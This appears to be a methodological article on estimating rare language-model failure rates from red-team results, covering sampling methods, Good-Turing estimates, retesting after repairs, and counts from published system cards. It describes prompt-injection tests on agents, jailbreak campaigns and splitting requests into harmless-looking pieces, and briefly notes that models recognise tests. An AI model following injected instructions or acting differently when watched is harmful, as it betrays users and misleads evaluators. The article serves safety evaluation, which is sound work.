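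Results for the hardest prompts also depend most on the judge. On the same responses, Biroli's lenient judge flagged 4.4% as harmful and the strict one 0.3%. A human reviewer agreed with 14% of the lenient judge's flags and 79% of the strict judge's. With stricter labels, up to 43 of the 400 prompts never produced a response labeled harmful. Biroli kept such prompts in the fit as censored observations, whose failure rates are known to be low but not how low. Dropping them made one model look considerably easier to break than it was.

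The straight-line forecast of Jones and colleagues has problems at the opposite end, with the prompts most likely to fail. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied it to real user prompts marked as toxic, scoring each prompt by the probability that a response begins with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest score was too low for all eleven models tested. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude, even though the deployment set had only about eight times as many prompts as the test set.

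The forecast error has several sources. Random variation in the top scores usually pushes the forecast up when the line is fitted to ten points. Curvature in the tail makes the forecast too low if scores rise faster than the line and too high if they rise more slowly. A rare kind of prompt that is missing from the test set makes the forecast too low. If one prompt in 5,000 is of a dangerous kind, a set of 1,000 has an 82% chance of containing none, while 100,000 deployment prompts will contain about twenty. When the test set contains none, the line is fitted entirely to other prompts, and improving the fitting method cannot recover the missing information.

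Schwarzer and Niekum therefore suggest fine-tuning models so that a forecast from a small set of inputs more accurately predicts the worst results on a larger set. In their two main experiments, this reduced the forecast's squared error by factors of 14 to 60. The method could make future models easier to assess, but it doesn't help a tester who has to judge a finished one.

### Reaching rates too low to observe

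Plain sampling takes a very large number of samples to measure failure rates that are low but still matter. Kim, Gu and colleagues calculate that measuring a failure rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of one in a million takes about ten million samples. Several newer methods need fewer because they make failures more common during the test and then correct the estimate to account for this.

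Importance sampling draws responses from an altered model that fails more often. Let P(x) be the probability that the original model writes response x, and Q(x) the probability that the altered one does. The tester averages P(x)/Q(x) over the sampled responses, counting passes as zero. If the altered model fails half the time, and the original is 5,000 times less likely to write each failing response, the original's estimated failure rate is 0.5/5,000, or 0.01%. At that rate, a tester who drew 500 samples from the original model would have a 95% chance of seeing no failures.

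Angell and colleagues built their altered models by shifting the original's internal activations, and tuned the shift so that the estimates varied as little as possible. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. However, their main comparison left out prompts for which 10,000 ordinary samples contained no failure, so it doesn't check the smallest estimates, some of which were below one in a billion. The altered model must also be able to produce every kind of failure that the original can. If it almost never produces one kind, the estimate will usually be too low, and there will be no way to detect the error from the sample.

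In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) leave the model unaltered. They pause generation at intervals and devote more samples to the unfinished responses that seem most likely to end in a failure. Each response carries a weight, so the extra copies don't inflate the estimate. The gain depends on being able to recognise those responses early. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) adapts a wider set of rare-event techniques to language models, to estimate probabilities and to study what rare outputs look like.

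Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), extrapolate from an altered model instead of reweighting its responses. They blended the token scores of Qwen 3 4B and a version of it that no longer refuses, in different proportions. When failures were not too common, the logarithm of the failure rate was roughly linear in the original model's share of the blend. For example, if the rate is 10% at a 60% share and 1% at a 70% share, extending the line to a 100% share gives 0.001% for the original model.

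Pernice and Aranguri tested the method on prompts with no failure in 100 responses, to see how well it separated those that failed at least once in 100,000 from those that didn't. It matched plain sampling while using up to 30 times fewer responses, and it did better than importance sampling. However, their version of importance sampling drew directly from the altered model, without the tuning that Angell and colleagues used. The results are good evidence that the method can rank prompts by risk, but weaker evidence that its estimated rates are accurate. Pernice and Aranguri acknowledge that the straight line is only an observed pattern and may not hold elsewhere.

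Testers can also save samples by choosing which prompts to sample further. After five responses to each prompt, Broadwater and Broadwater trained a program to predict failures from the wording and meaning of the prompts. They used it to rank the prompts that had not yet failed, then checked the ranking against 150 further responses to each. The top tenth contained 25.4% of the prompts that later failed for Qwen 2.5 7B and 18.7% for Gemma 3n E4B, compared with an expected 10% for a random choice. For Qwen, picking the prompts most similar to those that had already failed worked almost as well. A campaign with no failures, like the running example, would provide no examples of failure for training such a program.

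Kim and colleagues report a much larger reduction in runs for mathematics problems, where a small set of input values caused most of the failures. Concentrating on those inputs cut the number of runs by a factor of up to 156. As with any over-sampling of dangerous inputs, the tester must then reweight the results to match real use.

At the lowest failure rates, even checking an estimate is hard. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) covers probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and proposes a scoring method that lets the evaluator penalise underestimates and overestimates differently. This suits safety testing, where an underestimate usually does more harm.

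### What the methods assume about other prompts

Knowing one prompt's elicitation probability precisely is not enough to estimate another's. The methods differ in how they generalize from tested prompts to untested ones.

| Method | Independence between prompts | Resemblance of future prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Beta fit by Feng and colleagues | Each request's rate is a separate draw from one Beta distribution | Future requests come from the same distribution, with the same attack, model and judge |
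| Straight-line forecast by Jones and colleagues | Each prompt is a separate draw from one distribution | Future prompts come from that distribution, and the test set includes its most dangerous kinds |
| Importance sampling by Angell and colleagues | Not needed for one prompt, but needed for their forecast of the worst unseen prompt | Not needed for one prompt, but needed for the forecast |
| Extrapolation by Pernice and Aranguri | Not needed, since each prompt has its own line | The estimate covers only the tested prompt |
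| Directed sampling by Broadwater and Broadwater | Not assumed: the ranking works because similar prompts fail alike | The ranking covers only prompts in the test set |

All of them also treat repeated responses to one prompt as independent once its elicitation probability is fixed. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, calls this an approximation, because conditions on the server may affect many responses at once. The resulting intervals may be too narrow.

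Dependence between prompts is the greater worry for a red team that works from templates. In the running example, the ten highest scores could all come from one template. A line through them would then describe how that template's prompts vary, and could give a badly wrong estimate for the worst prompt from a new template. In the Beta fit, too, if prompts from one template have similar failure rates, 1,000 prompts determine a and b much less precisely than the standard formulas imply.

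An ordinary check on held-out prompts can miss this problem. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 innocent rewordings of each of 309 requests. They put a random 30% of the rewordings in a test set and successfully forecast the worst case among the rest. Because the split was random, nearly every request had rewordings in both sets, so the result shows only that the forecast works for new wordings of known requests. A red team can run a stricter check by holding out whole templates. Broadwater and Broadwater similarly kept all prompts with the same intent together, so their program was never given a prompt closely related to one it had to rank.

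Rewording a request can alone change the failure rate greatly. For one request, Angell and colleagues estimated that Phi-4, another small open model, would fail about once in a million responses with the original wording and 19% of the time with the most harmful of the 25 rewordings.

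## Failure modes not yet seen, and failures found and repaired

Repeated sampling measures how often a model fails on known prompts. A red team also needs to know how likely the model is to fail in ways the team hasn't seen, and how much the failure rate drops after the developer repairs the failures the team found.

Suppose instead that the 1,000 prompts in the running example were independent and that 12 of them failed. The team sorts the failures into modes, each a distinct way of failing, such as giving dangerous instructions because a character in a story asks for them. One mode accounts for six failures, another for two, and four others for one each. The missing mass is the total probability of the modes that have not yet occurred, which is the chance that the next prompt fails in a new way.

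### The modes that occurred once

The Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass is

f₁/n,

where f₁ is the number of modes that occurred exactly once and n is the number of tests. In the example it is 4/1,000, or 0.4%. The Fuzzing Book, a textbook on automated testing, traces the method to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who worked on the German navy's Enigma ciphers during the Second World War.

*Just Wing It* (Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj, 2024) explains the estimate as a leave-one-out calculation. The tester sets each test aside in turn and checks whether its failure mode occurs among the other 999. If the tests are independent, the one set aside is as good as a fresh test, so the check shows whether a fresh test would have revealed a new mode. Passes never count as new, because there are hundreds of others, and neither do failures whose mode occurred at least twice. Only the four failures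 whose modes occurred once count as new.

The algebra gives the same result. A mode with probability pᵢ remains unseen after n tests with probability (1 − pᵢ)^n, so the expected missing mass is Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^n. It occurs exactly once with probability n · pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(n−1), so the expected value of f₁/n is Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(n−1). The two sums differ only in the exponent, and on average f₁/n overestimates the missing mass by less than 1/n. The tester can compute f₁/n without knowing how many modes exist or how common they are.

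Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, gives related formulas for planning further tests. If f₁ modes occurred exactly once and f₂ exactly twice, the number of unseen modes is roughly f₁²/(2f₂), which is 16/2 = 8 in the example. Another 1,000 independent prompts should reveal about three of these and reduce the missing mass from 0.4% to about 0.24%. These forecasts are rough because only one mode in the example occurred exactly twice.

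Small samples make the estimate unstable. Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026) give an example in *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, in which a language model is asked 15 times which oil producer is a close ally of the United States. Its answers fall into six groups, three of which occur once. The estimate is therefore 3/15, or 20%, close to the 21% that they assume to be the true missing mass. But if the model had answered "Iraq" instead of "Qatar" once, "Iraq" would have occurred twice, only one group would have occurred once, and the estimate would have dropped to 1/15, or 7%. They propose pulling unstable estimates towards 50%, but their formula leaves an estimate of zero at zero.

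### From species to software defects

Ecologists use the same estimate for the chance that the next animal they catch belongs to a new species. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies it to fuzzing, which tests software automatically with large numbers of generated inputs. Each input corresponds to an animal, and the program's behaviour on that input corresponds to the animal's species. Böhme hypothesises that the rare behaviours a tester has found carry information about those not yet found. In a trial totalling 8.2 months of fuzzing on six programs, the estimates were reasonably accurate and improved as the campaigns went on.

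A fuzzing campaign that finds no errors can still produce an estimated error rate above zero, because Böhme counts every kind of behaviour as a species, such as each path through the program's code. A first error would be a new species, so the chance of an error can't exceed the chance of a new species. A red team could classify its 1,000 clean responses in the same way, by how the model refused or what it offered instead. If 30 kinds of response occurred only once, the limit would be about 30 in 1,000, or 3%, which is ten times the rule-of-three bound. The limit would be lower than that bound only if fewer than three kinds occurred once, and a tester can always arrange this by choosing broad categories. Böhme also points out that such guarantees cover only failures the judge can recognise.

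In fuzzing, a defect is common if the generated inputs often trigger it, which may have little to do with how people use the program. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) therefore treats each report from a trial release as a draw from the population of users. f₁/n then estimates the share of users who will encounter a defect that nobody has reported. This is more useful for a release decision than a count of remaining defects, because users may almost never encounter some of them.

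They call the estimate a conservative upper bound and test it on a simulated program with 20 equally common defects, where each report concerns one defect.

| Reports | Average estimate | Average true missing mass | Share of samples in which the estimate was high enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 29.28% | 27.66% | 53% |
| 50 | 8.09% | 7.65% | 57% |
| 100 | 0.63% | 0.59% | 89% |
| 200 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 100% |

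The estimate is higher than the true value on average, as the algebra implies. But with 25 reports it was too low in 47% of the samples, so it is far from a 95% upper bound.

The 89% at 100 reports is less reassuring than it looks, because the estimate was too low in almost every sample where a defect remained unseen. In about 89% of samples, all 20 defects had already appeared, so the missing mass was zero and no estimate could have been too low. In the other 11%, the missing mass was at least 5%, the probability of a single defect. The estimate could reach 5% only if at least five defects had appeared exactly once, which is very unlikely.

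A red team that needs a real upper bound can split its tests at random. The first 500 prompts determine which modes are known, and the other 500 are a fresh sample. If no prompt in the second set fails in a new mode, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 0.6% on the missing mass after the first 500. The missing mass can only shrink as the team observes more modes, so the bound also holds after the whole campaign.

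Both methods require a record of how often each mode occurred. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas warn that public defect lists usually contain each defect once, however many users encountered it, so every defect looks as if it occurred only once. A red team that publishes only a list of distinct weaknesses leaves out the same counts.

### Tests that repeat one another

Follow-up tests on known failures can make the estimate too low. Suppose the team in the first example retests each of the four failure modes it saw only once with ten paraphrases, and the model fails on all 40. The team now has 52 failures in 1,040 tests, and no mode has occurred only once. The estimate falls from 0.4% to zero, although the team has learned nothing about other modes. It should calculate the estimate from the original 1,000 prompts alone.

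A clean result also gives an estimate of zero, because no failure mode occurred exactly once. A tester with a clean result should report one of the earlier bounds instead.

Pananjady and colleagues show how large the error from dependence can be. In their example, each observation repeats the previous one with probability 1 − p and is otherwise a fresh draw from a huge number of equally likely kinds. An observation can't be the only one of its kind unless it differs from the one before, so the estimate averages at most about p. With 1,000 observations, 10,000 kinds and p = 1%, the sample contains about 11 kinds, so the missing mass is about 99.9%, but the estimate averages about 0.01%.

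Their remedy is to set aside a test's neighbours along with the test itself, so that the remaining tests are nearly independent of it. When a red team works from templates, a test's neighbours are the other tests in its family, meaning those made from the same template. The tester removes a whole family and checks whether its failure modes occur in any other family. The estimate is then the number of failures whose mode occurs in only one family, divided by the number of tests.

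Suppose that, in a campaign with 40 templates, one template produces twelve failures of one mode, another produces six of a second mode, and several templates share nine failures of a third. The ordinary estimate is zero. The family version, 18/1,000 or 1.8%, estimates the relevant quantity, which is the chance that a prompt from a new template fails in a new way. This figure is imprecise because only two templates contribute to it.

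Dependence can also make the estimate too high, when one test reveals several new things at once. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, describe an imaginary program in which a single unusual input reaches about a thousand pieces of code for the first time. At that input, the hundredth test, the number of pieces reached exactly once (f₁) jumps from 4 to 1,021. The Good-Turing estimate, f₁/n, becomes 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. Their method instead counts the tests that reached at least one of these pieces, which gives 3/100. On eight real programs, its median error was a fifth of the Good-Turing estimate's. A red team should likewise count a response once if it breaks three rules in three new ways.

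### What counts as one mode

The same failures can give very different estimates depending on how the team sorts them. Suppose all 12 failures in the first example involved a fictional scene, but each concerned a different weapon. If the team sorts them by disguise, they are one mode that occurred 12 times, and the estimate is zero. Sorting by weapon gives 12 modes that occurred once each, which raises the estimate to 1.2%. Merging modes never raises the estimate, because it can't create a new mode that occurred only once, and splitting modes never lowers it.

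*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) uses 1,533 short recordings from wearable motion sensors to estimate how much of real use falls into states with too few examples. Dividing the recordings by activity gave 14 states, adding the tilt of the sensor gave 44, and adding the intensity of movement gave 78. The estimated share of poorly covered use rose as the states became narrower. With an even finer division, about 95% of use fell into states with fewer than five examples.

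Attack prompts leave even more room for choice about what counts as a mode. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, assembled 67 basic attack techniques that can be combined into more than 100 million variants. A team that counts each variant as a mode will see nearly all its successful variants only once, but if it counts each technique instead, it may soon have seen every effective one several times.

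For a release decision, it makes sense to put two failures in the same mode if one repair would remove both. The missing mass is then the probability of failures that the planned repairs would not remove. Developers often learn which failures a repair removes only after making it, so the team should define its modes before testing and report the estimate under both a broader and a narrower definition. It should also treat severe failures separately, because the estimate weights modes by frequency rather than by how much harm they do.

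If two teams have tested the model, the overlap between their findings can be used to estimate the total number of failure modes. Suppose one team finds 12 modes and the other finds 10, with six on both lists. The first team found 60% of the second team's modes. If the teams worked independently, the first team probably found about 60% of all modes, so there are about 12/0.6 = 20 in total. The two lists together contain 16, which leaves about four unseen.

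Ecologists call this method capture-recapture, and *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) notes that researchers have used it to judge how complete a security audit of a language model is. Its known weakness is that it assumes the lists are independent. If both teams start from the same published attacks, their lists overlap more and the estimate is too low. The same happens if some modes are easy for everyone to find and others are hard. The lists alone aren't enough to tell whether the teams were independent.

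### Search that learns from its results

A skilled attacker who gets a partial answer will build on it, and many fuzzers similarly alter inputs that reached new code. Böhme's 2018 trial used a fuzzer of this kind and still reported good estimates. But Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that the standard estimators systematically and substantially understate the risk in such campaigns. An engineer who stops when the estimate looks low enough might need to run the campaign orders of magnitude longer to reach that level of risk.

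This happens because the chance of finding a particular error rises during the campaign. Suppose a fresh prompt has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a forbidden recipe, while a prompt that builds on a certain partial answer has a 2% chance. Until a tester obtains that partial answer, the recipe almost never appears, and nobody could infer it from the failure modes found so far. Afterwards, a prompt that builds on the partial answer is 2,000 times as likely to produce the recipe as a fresh one.

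Estimators designed for adaptive search don't yet solve the problem. Lee and Böhme tested one whose estimates were too low by a factor of at least 100 on all eight programs, and typically by a factor of about 2,600. Another's estimates were typically too high by a factor of about 70, which their own correction reduced to about 33. A red team can avoid the problem by drawing some prompts independently of earlier results and calculating the estimate from those alone. That estimate applies only to users who don't adapt, so the team has to assess adaptive attackers through whole campaigns.

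### Restarting the count after a repair

If the developer completely removes every known mode and changes nothing else, the remaining failure rate equals the missing mass. In the first example, the estimated failure rate falls only from 1.2% to 0.4%, because the repairs don't affect modes that nobody has found.

If a developer treats each repaired model as new and repeats the original test, a model can eventually pass without having improved. Littlewood and Wright raised this objection when they examined the procedure for their reactor shutdown program, after a regulator had proposed it as the cautious choice. A model that fails in 0.3% of uses has a 5% chance of passing a test of 1,000 independent prompts without a failure. If the developer repeats the test with new prompts after each failed attempt, but the repairs have no effect, the model has a 51% chance of passing at least once in 14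 attempts.

A restart also discards the failure as evidence of a higher failure rate. Littlewood and Wright's rule keeps every failure in the record and assumes that the repair changed nothing. Testing starts from a uniform prior and continues until the posterior meets the requirement. They calculate the total number of demands needed for either 99% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000 or a 99% chance that the next 46 demands will all pass.

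| Failures in the record | Total demands for the bound | Total demands for the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 4,602 |
| 1 | 6,635 | 9,229 |
| 2 | 8,402 | 13,855 |
| 3 | 10,041 | 18,481 |
| 9 | 18,778 | 46,239 |

If the first failure occurs on demand 1,000, the bound requires another 5,635 clean demands, about a thousand more than a restart would. If it occurs on demand 4,602, just before the system would have passed, the bound requires another 2,033. A restart is therefore too lenient when the first failure occurs before demand 2,033 and stricter than necessary when it occurs later.

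Restarting the test after a failure is always too lenient for the prediction. Even after a failure on demand 4,602, the prediction-based rule requires another 4,627 clean demands. After j failures in N demands, the chance that the next m demands all pass is about (N/(N + m))^(1+j), by the earlier formula for failure-free use. One failure squares the fraction, so N has to roughly double to restore the original chance. Littlewood and Wright prefer this rule for critical systems because it always makes the next test harder after a failure.

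A red team that wants 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.3% needs to test about 1,000 prompts if it finds no failures, about 1,580 if it finds one, and about 2,100 if it finds two.

The order of the tests matters if the team plans to stop at the first failure. In the reactor project, the testers found it convenient to run the demands in batches, one for each type of accident. Because this order was not random, they had to finish all the planned demands before counting failures, even if one occurred early in the first batch. A red team that works through its templates one at a time has to do the same.

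Littlewood and Wright defend the seemingly pessimistic assumption that the repair changed nothing, on the grounds that a single fault may contribute almost nothing to the overall failure rate. The Good-Turing estimate supports this. If 1,000 tests produce one failure, the observed failure rate and the estimated missing mass are both one in 1,000, so even a perfect repair leaves the estimate unchanged. The assumption is too pessimistic only when one mode has caused several failures, like the mode with six in the first example, because removing it then lowers the failure rate noticeably.

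The rule isn't cautious enough in another respect. Littlewood and Wright acknowledge that a repair can introduce a new fault, but their model ignores this. The risk is a greater concern for a language model, because retraining it to remove one failure can change its responses to any prompt. After retraining, an assessor can rely on the tests the old version passed only as far as they believe the new version is no worse.

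A repair can also expose failures that nobody could reach before. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas compare a defect to a closed door that hides other defects behind it. They argue that the estimate covers the hidden defects, because no more users can reach them than reach the door. This argument works for a defect that nobody has found. But suppose an agent often crashes at a login page. Because the crash has occurred many times, it adds nothing to f₁. Once the developer repairs it, the agent gets past the login page and may fail at later steps in ways the tests could not have revealed. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas acknowledge that the estimate is valid only for the version that the team tested.

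The rule for continuing after a repair also assumes independent trials. If one template produces ten failures and the other 39 produce none, entering ten failures in 1,000 trials overstates both the number of independent failures and the number of independent trials. Counting templates instead gives one failure in 40, with a 95% upper bound of about 11% on the share of vulnerable templates.

### Repairing the cause or the wording

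Let M be the missing mass, K the combined probability of the known modes, and g the share of K that a repair removes. If the repair has no side effects, the remaining failure rate is

M + (1 − g)K.

In the first example, M is about 0.4% and K about 0.8%. A repair that removes the shared weakness behind each known mode has a g close to 1 and leaves a failure rate of about 0.4%. A filter that blocks the exact wording of the 12 failing prompts has a g close to 0 and leaves a rate of nearly 1.2%, because few users will send those exact words.

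Both repairs are certain to pass a retest on the same 12 prompts, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the retest provides no evidence about which repair the developer made. More prompts from the same templates may not help either, because a filter that recognises a template's wording will block all of them.

Timm and colleagues rewrote public attacks before using them because they expected developers to have patched the exact prompts in circulation. They thought an attack's underlying mechanism would carry over to new prompts. They also tested expert-built attacks on two versions of xAI's model Grok. The number that worked reliably for requests about biological weapons fell from ten in Grok 4.3 to zero in Grok 4.5. In the other four areas they tested, the newer version was vulnerable to a similar or greater number. A retest limited to biology would have made the update look like a general improvement.

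To tell whether a repair fixed the cause of a failure or only blocked one wording, the team needs prompts that share the suspected cause but come from new templates. Suppose prompts with a fictional scene failed 40% of the time before the repair, and the developer believes the repair covers fiction in general. If it covers only the tested template, ten prompts from ten new fiction templates will all pass with probability 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. If only half of the new templates exploit the weakness, that probability rises to 0.8^10, or about 11%. Ten passes are then weaker evidence of a general repair, but still stronger than any number of passes on the old prompts.

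If the red team has ten templates that exploit the same weakness, it can report five to the developer and withhold the other five until after the retest. The developer can't tune the repair to templates they haven't seen, so comparing the failure rate on the withheld templates before and after the repair gives a fair estimate of g for that weakness. The red team can use the withheld templates this way only once, because the developer may tune the next repair to them.

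The team should also check the judge again after a repair, by planting known violations as before. If the developer trains the model to put a safety warning before risky answers, a judge that misreads such warnings will start to pass failures it used to catch, on both old and new templates.

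## What published red-team results let a reader estimate

People outside a red team can rarely rerun its tests, so their estimates depend on what the team publishes. The number of tests alone limits how low a failure rate they can infer from a clean result.

### Eight public test suites

Kaur audited eight public test suites that people cite to support safety claims. The smallest has 250 prompts and the largest 2,100. The table shows five of the eight, on the assumption that the tests in each are independent.

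| Suite | Prompts | Chance of a clean result at a 1% failure rate | Chance at a 0.1% failure rate | 95% upper bound after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 8.1% | 78% | 1.2% |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 4.3% | 73% | 0.95% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 1.8% | 67% | 0.75% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 0.5% | 59% | 0.57% |
| SafetyBench (Chinese subset) | 2,100 | practically 0 | 12% | 0.14% |

For each of the eight suites except XSTest, a model that fails once in a hundred uses has less than a 5% chance of passing. A model that fails once in a thousand uses will usually pass AdvBench, and it will pass even the largest suite about one time in eight.

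The suites are worse at comparing models. Suppose a new model fails in 0.5% of uses and the old one in 1%. Kaur calculates that the chance of detecting this difference is between 15% with XSTest and 59% with SafetyBench. Raising the chance to 80% would take about 3,700 prompts for each model. A developer can use AdvBench to argue that a model fails in less than 1% of uses, but can hardly use it to show that the model fails half as often as its predecessor.

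Kaur took only the sizes from the suites and assumed the failure rates, so the audit isn't a ranking of the suites by quality. The suites also measure different things. XSTest's 250 prompts are safe requests that a model should answer, and SafetyBench is multiple-choice, so a perfect score on either is weak evidence of how a model responds to an attack. Related prompts would weaken the results further. If AdvBench's prompts came in families of 25 with ρ = 0.1, the chance of missing a 0.1% failure rate would rise from 59% to about 77% under the Beta model.

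A larger suite would not fix a mismatch with real use. Kaur found nearly the same gap between attack prompts and ordinary user queries whether similarity was measured by shared words or by a neural network's representation of meaning. By Kaur's measures of distance between whole collections, AdvBench and HarmBench were also about as far from each other as from the user queries, so passing both isn't equivalent to passing one large sample of real use.

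These measurements don't cover real attacks. They also don't let a reader turn a bound on the failure rate in testing into a bound for deployment. That requires a limit on how much more common any one input is in deployment than in testing, which an average similarity between texts doesn't provide.

### Four prompts out of 328

Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 shows how an exact count can leave the relevant rate unknown. According to Kaur, Anthropic tested the model on 328 held-out prompts and sampled five responses to each. In four cases, the model produced a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal.

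The share of flagged prompts is 4/328, or 1.2%, with an exact 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% if the prompts are independent. But users experience the failure rate per response, and the card doesn't report how many of the 1,640 responses failed.

Suppose Anthropic flagged a prompt whenever at least one of its five responses failed. According to the card, one flagged prompt disrupted the model in about half of its responses, so it accounts for two or three failures. The other three flagged prompts account for one to five each. The total is then between 5 and 18 failures, or 0.3% to 1.1% of responses. If Anthropic instead flagged a prompt only when most of its responses failed, each of the 324 unflagged prompts could have had up to two failures, and the rate could be as high as 40%.

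The correlation between responses to the same prompt is just as uncertain. Under the first flagging rule, five failures split 2, 1, 1 and 1 across four prompts would give a ρ of about 0.1, while 18 failures split 3, 5, 5 and 5 would give about 0.9. Anthropic could have settled both the rate and the correlation by publishing the number of failed responses for every prompt.

Kaur reviewed nine documents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published about their models between 2023 and 2025. Only one result in the nine documents gave the exact numbers of failures and tests behind a harm rate, and no result came with the information about dependence between the tests needed to interpret it. Kaur calls the review preliminary.

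### Counts published in 2026

To calculate an interval for the failure rate from a percentage, a reader also needs the number of tests. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of hacking-related attacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 91.5% rate could mean 17 failures in 200 tests, which gives an interval of about 5% to 13%, or 170 in 2,000, which gives about 7% to 10%. OpenAI also retests Astra on jailbreaks from earlier testing periods, but its new rounds of automated red-teaming are better evidence that repairs fixed the underlying causes.

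Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, contains enough counts for a reader to estimate a failure rate. Several of its tests cover prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in material that an AI agent will read, such as a web page. In the browser test, attackers made ten attempts in each of 110 scenarios, and a program checked whether the agent had followed the hidden instruction. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, no attempt succeeded against Fable 5.1.

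The 95% upper bound on the success rate would be 0.27% if all 1,100 attempts were independent, and 2.7% if the attempts in each scenario always succeeded or failed together. The card also reports that 29 attempts succeeded without the safeguards, in ten of the scenarios. ρ would be about 0.19 if those successes were spread as evenly as possible over the ten, and about 0.69 if they were as concentrated as possible. Assuming that the correlation between attempts is similar when the safeguards are on, the Beta model narrows the bound to between 0.5% and 1.3%.

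That assumption may be wrong, since the safeguards could fail for different reasons than the model does. The attempts also share an origin, because the testers developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and reused them. None of the 110 scenarios would reveal a weakness found only in the newer system.

The tested system also included more than one model. When a safety filter blocks a request, an older Claude model may answer instead. In the browser test without safeguards against injection, this happened in about 16% of attempts, which accounted for 21 of the 29 successes. The success rate was therefore about 12% for the older models and 0.9% for Fable 5.1 itself. If the filter sent requests to older models twice as often, the overall rate would rise from 2.6% to about 4.4% without any change to the models.

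What counts as a trial matters even more in the computer-use test, where an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios. Two of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, in different scenarios. The success rate is 0.07% per attempt, with an upper bound of 0.22%, but 14% per scenario, with an upper bound of 39%. The per-scenario rate estimates how often an attacker who can try 200 times will succeed at least once, as long as the scenarios are independent.

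In the coding test, the attack success rate depended heavily on the attacker. On the same 40 scenarios, the success rate against Fable 5.1 was 9.3% with one version of the attacker and 56.9% with a version trained for longer on more varied attacks. Against Claude Opus 5, it rose from 2.7% to 90.9%, which reversed which model looked safer. A bound calculated from the first attacker's results would have been precise, but it would not have helped predict the second attacker's success rate.

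The card also contains an example of one cause affecting many tests. Some earlier runs labeled "without thinking", meaning the model answered without first writing out its reasoning, had allowed reasoning because a default setting had changed. More runs with the same setting would not have revealed the mistake. Readers also cannot tell from the counts whether a model recognised that it was being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often.

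### Hours, requests and disputed failures

The external testers' reports are harder to turn into a rate. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests to Fable 5.1, trying to make it reproduce known software exploits. It obtained no complete working exploit from the model alone. Treating the requests as independent would give an upper bound of about 0.05%, but the testers worked by hand and revised their approach as they went. The bound depends instead on the number of separate campaigns they ran, which Anthropic doesn't state. A single failed campaign would give an upper bound of 95%. Another company, 10a Labs, sent more than 6,700 manual and automated prompts without obtaining anything usable as a weapon, and the same problem applies.

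The number of failures also depends on what counts as one. Trajectory Labs reported eleven possible breaks. Anthropic judged one to be permitted use, and in the other ten the testers had divided the task into requests that each looked harmless. In four of those ten sessions the testers got a working exploit, but only with help from a less capable model. There were therefore no failures if Fable 5.1 has to produce the exploit alone, and four if it only has to help an attacker get one. A similar disagreement followed the launch of the earlier Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, a hacker claimed to have broken the model with a prompt, and Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak.

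A third tester, Gray Swan, used a clearer unit, the individual question. Its automated attacker tried to extract useful information in conversations about 100 harmful questions and got none. Treating each question as an independent trial gives an upper bound of 3% on the failure rate. This bound applies to this attacker and these questions, and it would be higher if several questions concerned the same kind of knowledge.

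Anthropic's election test shows how a result with no failures can look more certain than it is. The model responded harmlessly to 99.67% of 300 harmful requests, or all but one, with a reported margin of error of 0.66 percentage points. With the instructions used on Anthropic's website, the score was 100%, with no margin of error. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 1.6% for the result with one failure and 1.0% for the result with none, so the second is only slightly stronger evidence.

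### Two stages of judging

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) gives exact counts for three Anthropic models. An attacking model disguised 7,826 harmful requests from 55 subcategories. In one method it rewrote each request once to make it more persuasive, and in another it used the target's replies to search for a prompt that worked. A first judge scored the responses, and a panel of five other models reviewed the ones it flagged. An attack counted as successful if at least four of the five agreed.

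Persuasion succeeded on 33 of the 7,826 requests against Fable 5, or 0.42%. It succeeded on none of the roughly 725 cybersecurity requests. If those requests are independent, the upper bound on the success rate for cybersecurity is 0.41%. If all requests in a subcategory pass or fail together, there are effectively only seven trials and the bound is 35%.

The persuasive method's clean result against Fable 5 on cybersecurity requests is more informative because the same method succeeded on 51 of them against an older model, Opus 4.8. The method can therefore expose weaknesses of this kind, and Fable 5 is clearly more resistant to it. But the search method succeeded against Fable 5 on four cybersecurity requests, so the clean result doesn't extend to other methods of attack.

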